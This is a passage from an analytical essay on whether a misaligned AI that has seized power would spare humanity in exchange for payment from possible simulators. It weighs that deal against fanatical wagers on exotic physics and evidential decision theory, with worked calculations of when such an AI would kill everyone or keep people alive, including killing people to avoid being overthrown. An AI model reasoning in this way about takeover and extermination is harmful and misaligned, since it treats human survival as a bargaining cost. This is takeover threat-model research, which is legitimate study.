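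### A worked example

According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI's industrial expansion would by default kill people, perhaps by boiling the oceans, if keeping them alive took more resources than the AI was motivated to give up. Greenblatt had earlier put figures on both sides of this comparison while arguing with Soares about the deal. Suppose the AI gives up one part in 100 million (10^-8) of its universe to spare humanity, and in return can expect one part in a million (10^-6) of a universe elsewhere. It gives up about 200 galaxies and gets about 20,000, a net gain of 9.9 × 10^-7 of a universe.

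Greenblatt chose generous figures to avoid arguing about whether the payment was large enough, and thought the payers could probably offer much less. The cost of 10^-8 covers one year of delay on Matolcsi's estimate with aliens, or 50 years on Ord's without them. The payment is an expected value, so it already allows for the chance that nobody pays. Greenblatt also assumed that the payers' universe and the AI's have equal measure. If the payers' universe had only a hundredth of the measure of the AI's, the payment would be worth no more than the cost, and the AI would gain nothing from the deal.

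Nobody appears to have published work comparing these figures with a rival wager. The calculations below are new and no more reliable than the figures they start from.

Suppose the AI also has a wager that succeeds with probability *p* and pays *V* universes, where *V* is finite. The wager is worth *pV* universes on average. Write Δ*p* for the amount by which sparing humanity lowers the chance of success. An AI that values every universe equally should spare people if

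9.9 × 10^-7 > *V* × Δ*p*

The left side is what the AI gains from the deal, and the right side is what it loses on the wager by taking the deal. The comparison depends on the marginal effect, Δ*p*, rather than the wager's total value, *pV*. How the wager uses resources determines Δ*p*.

**A proportional wager.** Suppose the AI is looking for some object of enormous value, which is equally likely to be in any galaxy it can reach. Giving up one part in 100 million of its galaxies lowers its chance of finding the object by the same proportion, so Δ*p* is 10^-8 × *p*. The deal then costs it 10^-8 × *pV*, and this is more than the deal is worth when *pV* is above 99. Beyond that point the search crowds out the deal. (This assumes that the AI can still use a galaxy for paperclips after searching it. If searching used up the galaxy, the figure would be 100.)

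A fanatical agent reaches that point easily. If *p* is 10^-20, a prize of 10^22 universes is enough. The simulators could offer more, but their resources are limited, and there is no such limit on the prizes an AI can imagine. Even if the AI expected a whole universe from the simulators, the search would crowd out the deal once *pV* passed about 100 million. At the same odds, that requires a prize of 10^28 universes.

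Diminishing returns would make the deal harder, but not impossible, to crowd out. Suppose the first galaxies searched matter most, and doubling the number searched raises the chance of success by only 0.7 per cent. The loss from sparing people is then about a hundredth of what it was, and the search crowds out the deal only if *pV* reaches 9,900.

Other wagers are on projects that need a certain amount of material and gain nothing from more. The Virgo cluster has about a thousand galaxies and is close enough to stay within reach for billions of years. If a project needs one cluster of that size, an AI that has lost 200 distant galaxies out of 20 billion can still carry it out. Some projects can also wait. Ord notes that a civilisation trying to get as much computing as possible from a fixed supply of energy might do best to wait more than a trillion years, until the universe is colder. For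 a project like this, Δ*p* is zero, so the AI would gain by accepting the deal even if the project's prize were a googolplex of universes.

But Δ*p* has to be zero, or so small that the expected loss is less than the payment, and a fanatical agent will find that hard to believe. If the prize is a googolplex of universes, lowering the chance of success by one in a googol (10^100) outweighs any payment the simulators could make. The AI might use the extra galaxies to build a backup machine, guard the first one, or check the plans again. Like Beckstead and Thomas's civilisation in search of infinite value, it can always do a little more to improve its chances.

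The risk to the takeover could also make Δ*p* nonzero. An AI that loses power cannot complete even the project that needs the least material. If sparing people adds a one-in-a-billion chance of losing power, it lowers the wager's chance of success by a billionth of *p*. The wager then crowds out the deal when *pV* is above about 990, even though the AI has far more material than it needs. Habryka's objection is therefore stronger for a fanatical AI than for one that only wants the galaxies within its reach, because the fanatical AI would also lose its chance at the wager.

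**A pooled wager.** The AI may also be able to use what it wins from the simulators to pursue the rival wager. Suppose it can also search the simulators' universe, and its chance of success depends on the total number of galaxies it searches in both universes. Sparing humanity then gains it 19,800 galaxies to search, after subtracting the 200 it gives up. Δ*p* is negative because sparing humanity makes the rival wager more likely to succeed. The deal is worth 9.9 × 10^-7 × (1 + *pV*), so a larger rival prize gives a fanatical agent more reason to accept.

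For this to work, the prize has to be obtainable where the simulators give the AI its resources, and the simulators have to let the AI look for it. Matolcsi's terms forbid only the torture of sentient beings, so they would allow most projects. The resources also have to be useful from a distance, because an AI that needs to gather all its material into one machine gets no help from galaxies in another universe.

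The table gives the net value of sparing humanity in each case, in universes, with no added risk to the takeover.

| How the rival uses resources | *pV* = 10 | *pV* = 1,000 | *pV* = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8.9 × 10^-7 | −9.0 × 10^-6 | −0.01 |
| Fixed cost | 9.9 × 10^-7 | 9.9 × 10^-7 | 9.9 × 10^-7 |
| Pooled | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 9.9 × 10^-4 | 0.99 |

An AI may not know which row it is in. When the prize is very large, the fixed-cost row hardly matters, and the AI must weigh the loss in the proportional row against the gain in the pooled one. On these figures the gain is 99 times the loss, because the AI receives 100 galaxies for each one it gives up. An AI that thinks the pooled case even one ninety-ninth as likely as the proportional case should therefore spare humanity, however large *V* is. This result depends heavily on Greenblatt's generous ratio and on the AI being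 able to spare humanity safely. If sparing people added a one-in-a-million chance of losing power, that risk would cancel the gain, even for an AI that was certain the wager was pooled.

### The mistake of comparing totals

A fanatical AI with a rival wager is choosing between pursuing the rival with people alive and pursuing it with people dead, so a more valuable rival isn't in itself a reason to drop the deal. Suppose the rival is worth a thousand universes on average, about a billion times as much as the deal, and takes a fixed amount of resources that the AI can easily spare. Killing everyone then leaves the AI with an expected 1,001 universes, counting its own, and sparing them leaves it with 1,001.00000099. Sparing them is still better by 0.00000099 of a universe, because the rival adds the same thousand universes to both totals.

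Someone on the way to sign a contract worth a million pounds may see a £20 note on the pavement. The contract's value is a reason to leave the note there only if stopping would make them late.

Matolcsi discusses, but doubts, a related argument that human utilitarians who may be in a simulation should act as though the world were real. In base reality they could win the whole universe, whereas simulators would probably give them a few planets at most. One reason for his doubt is that the simulators' universe may be vastly bigger than ours. The argument is weaker still for an AI deciding whether to spare humanity, because an AI in base reality would win nearly all of the universe either way. Its decision affects only the 200 galaxies and possibly its safety and its other wagers.

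An AI may also refuse to give something up even when it is a small fraction of what the AI owns. An AI that values every galaxy equally cares just as much about the 200 galaxies whether or not it has 20 billion others. It might not give up even one galaxy to satisfy a slight preference for keeping people alive. A proportional rival also increases what the AI gives up by sparing humanity. When *pV* is 1,000, each galaxy is worth 1,001 times as much to the AI as the paperclips it could make there, because the galaxy also adds to its chance of winning the larger prize. Sparing humanity then means giving up the equivalent of about 200,000 galaxies in return for 20,000.

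### The same choice with a ceiling on value

The results are very different for an agent with bounded utility. Suppose the AI values *x* universes at

*u*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 1)

The AI's utility is 0 with no universes, 0.5 with one and 0.9 with nine, and it never exceeds 1, however many universes the AI has. Suppose the AI starts with one universe and the rival wager again has a probability of 10^-20.

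The deal takes the AI from 1 universe to 1.00000099, which raises its utility by about 2.5 × 10^-7. The rival wager can raise the AI's utility by at most 0.5, from 0.5 to the ceiling of 1, and has a 1 in 10^20 chance of succeeding. Its expected gain is therefore at most 5 × 10^-21, whether the prize is a trillion universes or a googolplex. The deal is worth about 50 trillion times as much, so it would be the better choice even if sparing humanity eliminated the rival's chance of success.

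Comparing totals works here because a wager can't lose more than its whole value. If that value is less than the gain from the deal, no marginal effect on the wager can outweigh the gain, so the rival is harmless. A larger value doesn't by itself show that the rival is dangerous.

The figure for the deal may also be too low, because it is calculated as if the AI already has a universe and the deal adds to it. An AI in a simulation starts with nothing real, and with this utility function a small gain is worth about four times as much from that starting point.

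A bounded agent can still turn down the deal for a rival wager that is likely enough to succeed. Suppose the rival has an enormous prize and can succeed only if the AI destroys the Earth immediately. It then crowds out the deal if its chance of success is above about one in two million. If not destroying the Earth immediately would reduce the rival's chance by only one part in 100 million of that chance, as with a proportional wager, the rival has to be about 98 per cent likely to succeed, so it can't be a long shot. At such high odds the deal is worth less than usual, because the AI will probably end up near its ceiling without it.

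An agent with the function above is half satisfied by one universe. If the AI instead needed 10^30 universes to be half satisfied, its utility would be *x* / (*x* + 10^30), and one universe would give it almost no utility. The deal would then add only about 10^-36. A rival with a large enough prize would add nearly 10^-20, even with *p* still at 10^-20. If the rival were proportional, sparing humanity would reduce its value by about 10^-28, which is 100 million times what the deal adds. The AI would turn down the deal, even though its utility is bounded.

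## Wagers on infinite lifetimes and unlimited computation

Physicists and logicians, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, have suggested several ways an AI could win a prize of 10^22 universes, or even a googolplex of them. An AI might live forever on a finite supply of energy, think infinitely many thoughts as the universe collapses, make new universes, or use a black hole to watch an infinite computation finish. Current physics counts against all four, but a fanatical agent can accept that and still bet on them. The danger to humanity therefore depends on what each bet would require.

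### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson begins his defence of fanaticism with a bet of this kind, which he calls Dyson's Wager. Someone can give $2,000 to either of two charities. One distributes bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria with the money. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers could run happy minds for ever. Expected value theory favours the research even if the donation has only one chance in 10^100 of bringing this about and the bednets would save a billion lives.

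Wilkinson acknowledges that the physics is doubtful, citing an argument by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, that our universe seems to have the wrong structure for this scheme and its best-known alternative. He replies that the scheme only has to be possible.

He also stipulates that the research would succeed "with (and only with)" the donation. An AI deciding whether to spare humanity can't assume that its work on positronium would succeed only if it took the Earth, since it could still use nearly all the rest of the universe for that work.

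The prize must also be something the agent wants. Wilkinson measures the prize in happy lives, and a computer that runs minds for ever would produce infinitely many. A paperclip maximiser gains nothing from endless computation unless it leads to more paperclips, and a finite amount of matter can make only a finite number of them. The wager would tempt an AI that values its own survival, simulated minds or completed computations.

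### Living for ever on a finite supply of energy

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the original scheme in *Time without end* (1979), which asked whether life could survive indefinitely in a universe that never stops expanding and cooling. He supposed that a mind could move into a colder body and would then run more slowly without noticing any difference. If so, in a year the mind has a number of thoughts proportional to its temperature *T* but uses energy proportional to *T*². A mind at half the temperature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the energy, so each thought takes half as much energy.

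At first it seems that such a mind could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of energy just by continuing to cool. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* gives the condition that its temperature falls in proportion to 1/*t*^α, where *t* is time and α is more than ½ but no more than 1.

The difficulty is getting rid of waste heat. At low temperatures, the most heat that a body can radiate is proportional to *T*³, which falls faster than the heat the mind produces. Below a certain temperature, the body would warm up again. The physicists Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, put that limit at about

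*T* = (*Q* / *N*) × 10^-12 kelvin

Here *Q* measures the complexity of the mind (Dyson's estimate for a human being is about 10^23) and *N* is the number of electrons in the radiator. A larger radiator lowers the limit, but a finite supply of matter can lower it only so far.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. The mind wakes for a smaller and smaller fraction of the time, and its body goes on radiating heat while it sleeps. If the waking fraction falls in step with the temperature, and the temperature falls in proportion to 1/*t*^*p*, then

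thoughts ∝ ∫ *t*^(−2*p*) d*t*, and energy ∝ ∫ *t*^(−3*p*) d*t*

The first total grows without limit if *p* is ½ or less, and the second stays finite if *p* is more than ⅓, so any value above ⅓ and up to ½ works. If *p* is 0.4, then each time the universe's age increases 32-fold, the mind roughly doubles the number of thoughts it has ever had and uses half of its remaining energy. Its temperature and the fraction of time it is awake both fall to a quarter of what they were.

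Such a mind would also need room for its memories. Digital storage made from a fixed amount of matter would eventually fill up. *Scientific Eschatology* describes Dyson's alternative of recording information in the angles between a finite number of objects, such as stars. As space expands, the amount of information this arrangement can hold has no fixed limit.

Dyson assumed that the expansion of space would keep slowing down, but astronomers have since found that it is speeding up. If a cosmological constant (a fixed energy of empty space) is causing this, space will always contain faint radiation at a constant temperature. A mind couldn't become colder than that without using energy for refrigeration. Each thought would therefore require a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts.

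Krauss and Starkman argue that hibernation would fail even without the acceleration. The alarm clock that wakes the sleeper uses energy, and it will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. Erasing old memories to make room for new ones also uses energy. A finite machine that erased nothing could only rearrange the same data, which they don't count as life. They conclude that no civilisation can have infinitely many thoughts, though one might last more than 10^50 years. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* calls the question controversial for a universe whose expansion slows, and the outlook much worse for one with dark energy (whatever causes the acceleration).

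### Thinking faster as the universe collapses

Dyson thought that a universe that stopped expanding and collapsed would burn everyone in it, and wondered whether intelligent life could break it open. The physicist Frank Tipler instead came to think that only a collapsing universe could support endless life.

Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, starts from the result that in a closed universe (one that is finite in size, with no edge), the positive energy of matter and radiation exactly balances the negative energy of gravity. As the universe shrinks to nothing, the gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the positive energy must rise without limit. Tipler argues that life could use this energy to think faster and faster, and so have infinitely many thoughts before the universe ends, even though it would last a finite time by any ordinary clock. *The Beginning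 and the End* (2013) quotes a summary by the physicist David Deutsch, in which memory and the number of possible computing steps are also unlimited.

The universe would have to collapse in a particular way, so that all its parts stayed in contact until the end. Tipler, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe*, accepts that this would almost never happen by chance and that the collapse would be chaotic. Intelligent life would have to steer it by making infinitely many adjustments. He takes this as evidence that life must survive, because he thinks the known laws of physics would otherwise contradict one another. But if physics guaranteed the result, sparing the Earth could not prevent it, so an AI would have no reason to kill anyone to bring it about.

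The accelerating expansion of the universe is a problem for Tipler too. *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons* says that a positive cosmological constant would keep space expanding for ever, but that the acceleration could be temporary. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its density. Expansion speeds up while *w* for the universe as a whole is below −⅓. If that value eventually rose above −⅓ and stayed there, a closed universe would still collapse.

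The physicists Ellis and Coule separately objected that the amount of information a universe can hold shrinks with its size and would reach zero at the end. *Genesis* replies that the limit they used can't apply so late in the collapse, because it would then violate the second law of thermodynamics at energies where physicists expect that law to hold.

### Making universes and watching infinite computations

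In 1987 the physicists Edward Farhi and Alan Guth considered whether anyone could create a universe in a laboratory. According to the theory of inflation, our universe grew from a tiny region of "false vacuum", a state with so much energy that it makes space expand explosively. A similar region made today would look like a small black hole from outside, while its interior expanded into a new space and lost contact with ours. This might take only kilograms of matter, but someone would have to compress it to an extraordinary density.

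Farhi and Guth found that, in Einstein's theory of gravity, a region large enough to keep growing must have started from a singularity like the one at the Big Bang. Nobody knows how to make one. In 1990, with Jemal Guven, they studied a smaller region that would normally collapse but might turn into a growing one through quantum tunnelling. This seems possible, but extremely unlikely except at energies far beyond those of any accelerator. Krauss and Starkman mention new universes as a possible way round the limits they derive, but consider the idea vastly more speculative than anything else they discuss.

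It isn't clear what an AI would gain from a universe it couldn't enter. The wager is attractive only if the AI cares about what exists there and either can influence it or expects to like it anyway.

The fourth idea is hypercomputation. Alan Turing proved that no ordinary program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program runs for ever, no amount of waiting will show that it never stops. In 1992 the philosopher Mark Hogarth described spacetimes permitted by Einstein's equations in which an observer can see all of another object's infinite future in a finite time. Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed in 2002 that a rotating black hole could make this possible. A computer stays outside the hole, runs the program and sends a signal if it stops, while the observer falls in. By the time she reaches a certain boundary inside the hole, any signal the computer will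 ever send must have arrived, so if she has received none, she can conclude that the program never stops.

This plan has several problems. The signals gain energy without limit as the observer nears the boundary, which is probably unstable in a real black hole. She cannot come back out, so the answer is useful only inside. Black holes also evaporate, as Dyson notes in discussing Stephen Hawking's work, and the hole might disappear long before the computation finished.

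The computer outside has to run for ever, so Krauss and Starkman's objections to Dyson apply to it too. It also needs unlimited memory, because a machine with a fixed number of bits has finitely many states and must eventually stop or repeat itself, and an ordinary computer can in principle detect either outcome. A hypercomputer is therefore useful only if the AI already has unlimited storage and an unlimited lifetime, so a bet on one is less likely to succeed than the bets on storage and lifetime that it depends on.

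### Whether attainable value is finite

In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that no decision can have infinite consequences unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. We can reach only a finite amount of matter, because the accelerating expansion of the universe keeps us from ever getting to anything beyond about 14.5 billion light years. We also have only a finite time to use it, because matter will eventually decay and black holes will evaporate. Physics also limits how much information a given amount of space and energy can hold. By one standard calculation, the reachable universe could store at most 8.3 × 10^121 bits. That many bits can be in only a finite number of states, so there is a best state, and it is only finitely better than the worst.

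They consider how this could be wrong. Unlimited expansion would require *w* to rise above −⅓ and stay there, and they cite a measured value for dark energy of −0.98, give or take 0.06. The predictions of proton decay and of every other process that destroys structure would also have to be wrong. In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a large galaxy survey, reported hints that dark energy is weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. Even if the hints are right, *w* would still have to rise a long way to reach −⅓.

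They also argue that new theories tend to place stricter limits on what is possible. Relativity and quantum mechanics ruled out many things that Newton's physics allowed, so the fact that physics will change is little reason to expect it to permit infinities.

This is a good case that infinite prizes are very unlikely. But a fanatical agent needs only a probability above zero to pursue them, and Sandberg and Manheim do not claim that the probability is zero. They concede that any chance that they are wrong would give an infinite expected value.

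In the discussion below *The Upper Limit of Value*, Manheim's announcement of the paper, one reader put the chance that physics permits infinities after all at more than 0.1 per cent. An agent that ignores risks below one in 100,000 would still have to take that possibility seriously, though the chance that an AI could exploit such physics might be far lower. Manheim answered that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways. He found it hard to accept that an agent pursuing infinite value would have to plan for those unlikely cases and neglect the enormous finite value that is almost certainly available, but a fanatical agent does behave this way.

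The first of the paper's two further replies is that the usual reasons for ignoring risk and maximising expected value don't apply to a single bet on the laws of physics, because nobody can hedge that bet or repeat it until the gains and losses average out. However, Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism don't rely on repetition, and an AI that already cares only about expected value doesn't need a reason to.

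The other is that some probabilities are too small to matter. If no possible evidence could convince an agent that it had won a prize, they see no sense in the agent pursuing that prize. But they set the limit very low, at one divided by the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, or roughly one in 10^(4 × 10^122). A chance of one in 10^100 is far above that limit, so the limit doesn't rule out Dyson's Wager.

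Finite limits would not protect the simulator deal anyway. Sandberg and Manheim remark that a misaligned AI might want only to store the largest possible number in the part of its memory that records its success. The largest number that could be written out in 8.3 × 10^121 bits has about 2.5 × 10^121 digits, far more than a googolplex has. For such an AI, every extra bit doubles the value of the outcome. On the earlier estimate, sparing humanity would take up one part in 100 million of its universe, so the deal would halve that value about 8 × 10^113 times. The AI would turn down the deal without betting on any new physics, because only an offer of more storage than it could get by conquest would interest it.

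### What the bets would require from the Earth

The four bets differ in what they would need.

| Bet | Matter and energy | Time | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibernation | A finite store and a radiator | For ever, mostly after the stars have gone out | How to build an alarm clock that never fails |
| Collapse | Eventually, everything | Billions of years before the collapse even begins | How to steer a chaotic universe |
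| Laboratory universe | Perhaps kilograms for each attempt, at extreme density | Probably little for each attempt | How gravity behaves at very high energies |
| Black-hole computer | A rotating black hole and unlimited memory | For ever, outside the hole | How to survive the fall and read the signal |

An AI can win one of these bets only if the physics behind it is right, so it should assume that physics when working out what it would lose by sparing humanity. Much of the loss from delay comes from the accelerating expansion of space, but hibernation and the collapse both require the acceleration to end. In Dyson's universe, the number of galaxies in view grows as the square of time, and in Tipler's, all the galaxies come back. An AI that waited a year would therefore not lose three galaxies permanently. It could still lose some to rival civilisations, and Krauss and Starkman doubt that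 anyone could gather unlimited energy even in a more favourable universe, so an early start might have some value.

The AI could also wait to use the Earth's matter. Matolcsi's terms protect people on Earth for at least a billion years, whereas Dyson calculates that the last stars will burn out after about 10^14 years. An AI preparing for the time after that could keep its promise and still use much of the Earth's matter later, provided that it could move the inhabitants without harming them. It would have to keep the sun shining in the meantime, and over a billion years the sun converts about 22 times the mass of the Earth into light. But the AI could collect the light that misses the Earth, which is nearly all of it.

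Tipler expects intelligent life to consume much more, including planets, stars and eventually galaxies. He says that any permanent limit on how much matter it may convert to energy would doom it. If he is right, an AI could not leave the Earth alone forever, but it could leave it until late in a process that takes billions of years. The Earth is also such a small part of the total matter that the collapse would hardly ever depend on it.

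But "hardly ever" is not enough for a fanatical agent, as with any enormous finite prize. Even a hibernator gains a little from more matter because, as Krauss and Starkman note, a larger alarm clock can last longer, though not forever.

Hibernation could also be a pooled wager, one that the simulators' payment helps the AI to win. It works with any sufficient store of energy, so for this purpose ten planets could be nearly as good as 20 billion galaxies. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is in a simulation whose makers will reward it, and a 90 per cent chance that it is in base reality. Suppose also that hibernation has the same small chance, *a*, of being possible in either universe. If the AI kills everyone, its chance of an endless life is 0.9*a*. If it spares them, and doing so adds a risk *r* of losing everything in base reality, its chance is

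0.9*a*(1 − *r*) + 0.1*a*

This is higher as long as *r* is less than one in nine. Neither the size of the prize nor the value of *a* affects the answer. If ten planets made a hibernator only a ten-thousandth as likely to succeed, perhaps because its alarm clocks would be less reliable, *r* would have to be below about one in 90,000. Even that is a larger risk than most of those considered earlier. The calculation treats any two endless lives as equally good and assumes that the simulators would let the AI keep its planets forever.

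Laboratory universes are more dangerous to people on Earth, because every kilogram of matter might be used for another attempt to create one. If an attempt took ten kilograms, the Earth would provide enough for about 6 × 10^23 attempts. An AI that wanted only one new universe might be almost certain to get it without the Earth, but an AI that wanted as many as possible would always have a use for more matter. On Greenblatt's figures, the deal would still give it a hundred galaxies for each one it gave up, which it could use for further attempts. The simulators might not allow this, because they would want an assurance that the AI wasn't creating places where sentient beings suffer, and the AI couldn't give that assurance about a universe that neither of them could look into.

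A black-hole computer needs a black hole rather than a planet, and the universe already has many black holes. The Earth could add a little to the computer's memory, but the AI wouldn't need a hypercomputer if a finite amount of memory were enough.

### Searching before acting

An AI might not bet on any of these ideas until it had looked for better ones. In an online debate about fanaticism, one participant suggested that the best plan might be to fill the universe with computers and have them look for ways to produce infinite value under every metaphysical theory consistent with what we know. The computers would run until the heat death of the universe before anyone tried to act.

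Taken literally, the plan fails because no usable energy remains after heat death. The AI would have to keep some in reserve and choose a date to stop searching. Choosing that date is awkward for a fanatical agent, because one more year of searching always adds a little to the chance of finding an infinite prize. If a small reserve would be enough to collect the prize, the AI should put nearly everything else into the search.

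This makes the search a proportional wager, with diminishing returns because many of the computers would be checking similar ideas. It therefore seems to threaten the Earth more than a bet that needs only a fixed amount of resources.

The timing again makes the Earth less valuable to the AI than it seems. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings, so an AI that plans to search until heat death would do most of its computing long after the first billion years. It would have reason to collect distant galaxies quickly, before they drift out of reach, but the Earth will stay close by. Tipler expects the expanding sun to swallow the Earth within about six billion years, so the AI would have ample time to use the material after keeping its side of the deal.

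The AI might still kill people early on to prevent them from overthrowing it. But an AI that intends to find out what is valuable before it acts does not yet know what it will need. It might find a use for living people, and, as Turchin points out, it cannot undo an extermination. Detailed records might serve the same purpose, however, so the AI has a stronger reason to preserve information about humanity than to leave people alive.

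## Wagers on a very large world

The bets on unusual physics would increase what an AI could do with its own universe, but an AI can also bet on what lies outside that universe. If reality contains enormously many copies of the AI, a single choice may determine what all of them do. And if some other universes have far more room for paperclips than ours, a little influence over one of them could be worth more than every galaxy the AI can reach. In either case, the effects elsewhere seem to outweigh anything the AI does here, including what it does to the Earth.

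### Universes richer than ours

Wei Dai argued for caring about richer universes in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018). He wrote for total utilitarians who might be disappointed that our universe can hold only a limited number of happy lives. His argument relies on Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, which Dai takes to imply that every mathematical structure exists as a universe. Some of these universes would have vastly more computing power than ours, and many of them would contain simulations of our world. The simulations need not be deliberate, because a large enough universe may happen to contain a process that matches ours. If we escaped such a simulation, or the simulators let us out, we would have some control over the richer universe.

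Dai also describes a stranger kind of influence, which doesn't require a simulation. A halting oracle is a hypercomputer that can tell whether any program ever stops. On Tegmark's hypothesis, universes with halting oracles exist. Suppose somebody in one of them asks about a program that works out the history of our world and stops only if the AI that conquers the Earth spares its people. The oracle can answer without running the program step by step, but its answer and whatever the questioner does next still depend on what the AI decides. Dai adds that superintelligent beings might work out our decisions by reasoning about them, without an oracle. One reader objected that a narrower hypothesis, on which only computable structures exist, rules oracles out. But the possibility of oracles would still matter to a fanatical agent that gave the wider hypothesis some chance of being true.

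Dai would have a superintelligence use a fraction of our universe's resources to look for richer universes it can influence and work out what to do about them. He warns that no experiment could correct its mistakes. For example, it might misjudge how to value the strange things in another universe and waste far more than our whole universe is worth. He therefore gives priority to making people, and the AIs they build, better at philosophy.

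For an AI that has taken over, this search would be a proportional wager, since more computing would slightly raise the chance of success. But the AI would have little reason to hurry, because the Earth's matter would still be there later. One suggestion in the discussion of Dai's essay was that the AI could wait for a period of history that civilisations like ours seldom simulate, so that fewer of its simulated copies would spend resources on the same project.

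Dai isn't sure whether his argument is a form of Pascal's mugging. He allows that a solution to the mugging might also show that we shouldn't try to leave our simulation, but he doesn't think the two cases are similar enough to make this very likely. He advises getting into a position from which we can find out the right thing to do, and says this is nothing like paying the mugger. A new AI that took this advice would avoid irreversible steps, such as exterminating humanity. But losing power is irreversible too, so the AI would still have to weigh the risk that living people pose to it.

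Another reader accepted that richer universes might be worth many times more than ours, but doubted that anyone can care about payoffs much bigger than an exponential. Dai had mentioned 3^^^3 lives, which is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s. The reader noted that such a limit would help with Pascal's mugging. One could keep tossing a coin and asking the mugger to influence the result. Each failure would reduce the mugger's credibility by some factor, so it would fall exponentially and could keep pace with a promise that grew exponentially. The reader admitted that this might be too convenient.

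The limit would do little to restrain an AI. It is a guess about what people can care about, and a paperclip maximiser would value 3^^^3 paperclips at exactly that number. Exponential growth also has no ceiling, so an agent that respects the limit can still be fanatical. In the same discussion, Dai compared a universe that supports 10^120 operations, roughly what ours may allow, with one that supports 10^(10^120), which is only exponentially larger. If each failed toss halved the mugger's credibility, it would take about 3.3 × 10^120 tosses to offset a prize that large, more than three times the number of operations our universe may allow.

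### The Evidentialist's Wager

An AI may be able to affect distant copies of itself without finding or contacting them, because they reason as it does. Whether this matters to the AI depends on its decision theory. Causal decision theory recommends the action likely to cause the best result, while evidential decision theory recommends the action that gives the strongest evidence of a good result.

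*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) uses a case in which causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would take only box B, and is empty if she foresaw that you would take both. Under causal theory, you should take both boxes, because the doses are already in place and taking both saves one more life. Under evidential theory, you should take only box B, because people who do so nearly always find ten doses in it.

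If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only box B saves 9.9 lives on average by evidential theory's calculation and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. By causal theory's calculation, taking both saves one more life than taking only box B. Someone who is 99 per cent confident in causal theory, and who weighs each theory's stakes by their confidence in it, should take both boxes, because the weighted stakes are 0.99 lives for causal theory and 0.088 for evidential theory. The stakes for evidential theory would have to be more than 11.25 times as large for taking only box B to be the better choice.

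A large universe could easily make the stakes high enough for evidential theory to decide your choice. Many people like you will face similar choices, and your taking one box is evidence that they will too. Evidential theory counts the lives they save, but causal theory ignores those lives because you don't cause the decisions that save them. Eleven exact copies of you would be enough. If your choice makes each of the others only 1 per cent more likely to take one box, each counts as a hundredth of a copy, and 1,025 of them are enough. MacAskill and colleagues regard these numbers as conservative because they cite an estimate that the Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives. They say the argument works equally well for functional decision theory, a newer rival to causal theory.

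The argument assumes that an agent should hedge when it is unsure which decision theory is right. MacAskill and colleagues support this with a case in which box A contains a million doses if the predictor has filled it, and the other box contains only a stick of gum. Taking both boxes for the sake of the gum seems absurd even to someone who leans towards causal theory. Their main worry is a regress, because an agent that is unsure about decision theories should also be unsure how to hedge between them, how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. They leave open whether hedging is right, and argue only that an agent that does hedge should usually follow evidential theory.

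They also describe a case in which correlation lowers the stakes. An evil twin faces the same kind of choice with half as much money, and gives his winnings to a cause that works against your charity. Taking one box is then better by $4,800 instead of $9,600 according to evidential theory, while taking both is still better by $10,000 according to causal theory. But they think it would be a striking coincidence if the effects of very many correlated agents cancelled out like this.

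If the universe is infinite, as many leading theories in cosmology imply, infinitely many copies of the agent save lives whatever it does, so the totals are equal. MacAskill and colleagues respond by comparing expected value within larger and larger regions centred on the agent. One option is better if it has higher expected value in every region above some size. As the regions grow, the stakes under evidential decision theory grow without limit while those under causal decision theory stay the same, so any confidence above zero in evidential theory is enough for it to determine the choice. This is itself a kind of fanaticism, since the agent acts on a theory even if it thinks that theory is almost certainly false. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that their rule conflicts with the principle that one world is better than another if it contains the same people, with some better off and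 none worse off.

### How the wager strengthens the deal

MacAskill and colleagues address their argument to altruists, but it requires only that the agent care about results it doesn't cause. A paperclip maximiser meets this condition if it values paperclips wherever they are, but an AI that wants only its own survival does not.

Matolcsi regards his deal as acausal trade, and the wager helps the deal most when it works that way. An AI that may be in a simulation has a causal reason to spare people, because it may be rewarded. That reason would disappear if the AI became certain that it was in base reality. The AI would still have an evidential reason as long as its simulated copies reasoned similarly, because sparing people would be evidence that the copies had done the same and that the simulators had rewarded them.

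On Greenblatt's figures, such an AI gives up 10^-8 of a universe to spare humanity and can expect 10^-6 of a universe elsewhere. Causal theory counts only the loss, while evidential theory counts a net gain of 9.9 × 10^-7, which is 99 times the loss. An AI that hedges between the two should therefore spare people if it is more than 1 per cent confident in evidential theory. If 1,000 other AIs, in worlds like this one, will make the same choice for the same stakes, the gain is about a thousand times larger and the causal loss is unchanged, so a confidence of one in 99,000 is enough. If the AI's choice changes the probability of theirs by only 1 per cent, it needs a confidence of about one in 1,090.

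This can protect the deal from some rival wagers. If a proportional wager is worth 50 universes on average, the AI gives up 5.1 × 10^-7 of a universe by sparing people, counting both the lost galaxies and the reduced chance of winning. Under evidential theory, the deal is still better by 4.9 × 10^-7 of a universe. Without correlated AIs, the AI would have to be at least 51 per cent confident in evidential theory to accept, but with a thousand exact copies, a confidence of about one in 960 would be enough.

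If a proportional wager is worth more than 99 universes, no number of copies helps, because evidential theory itself recommends killing people. Each additional copy increases what the AI expects to lose by sparing people. The wager on a very large world gives the AI a reason to follow evidential theory, but can't change what the theory recommends.

### What a larger world multiplies

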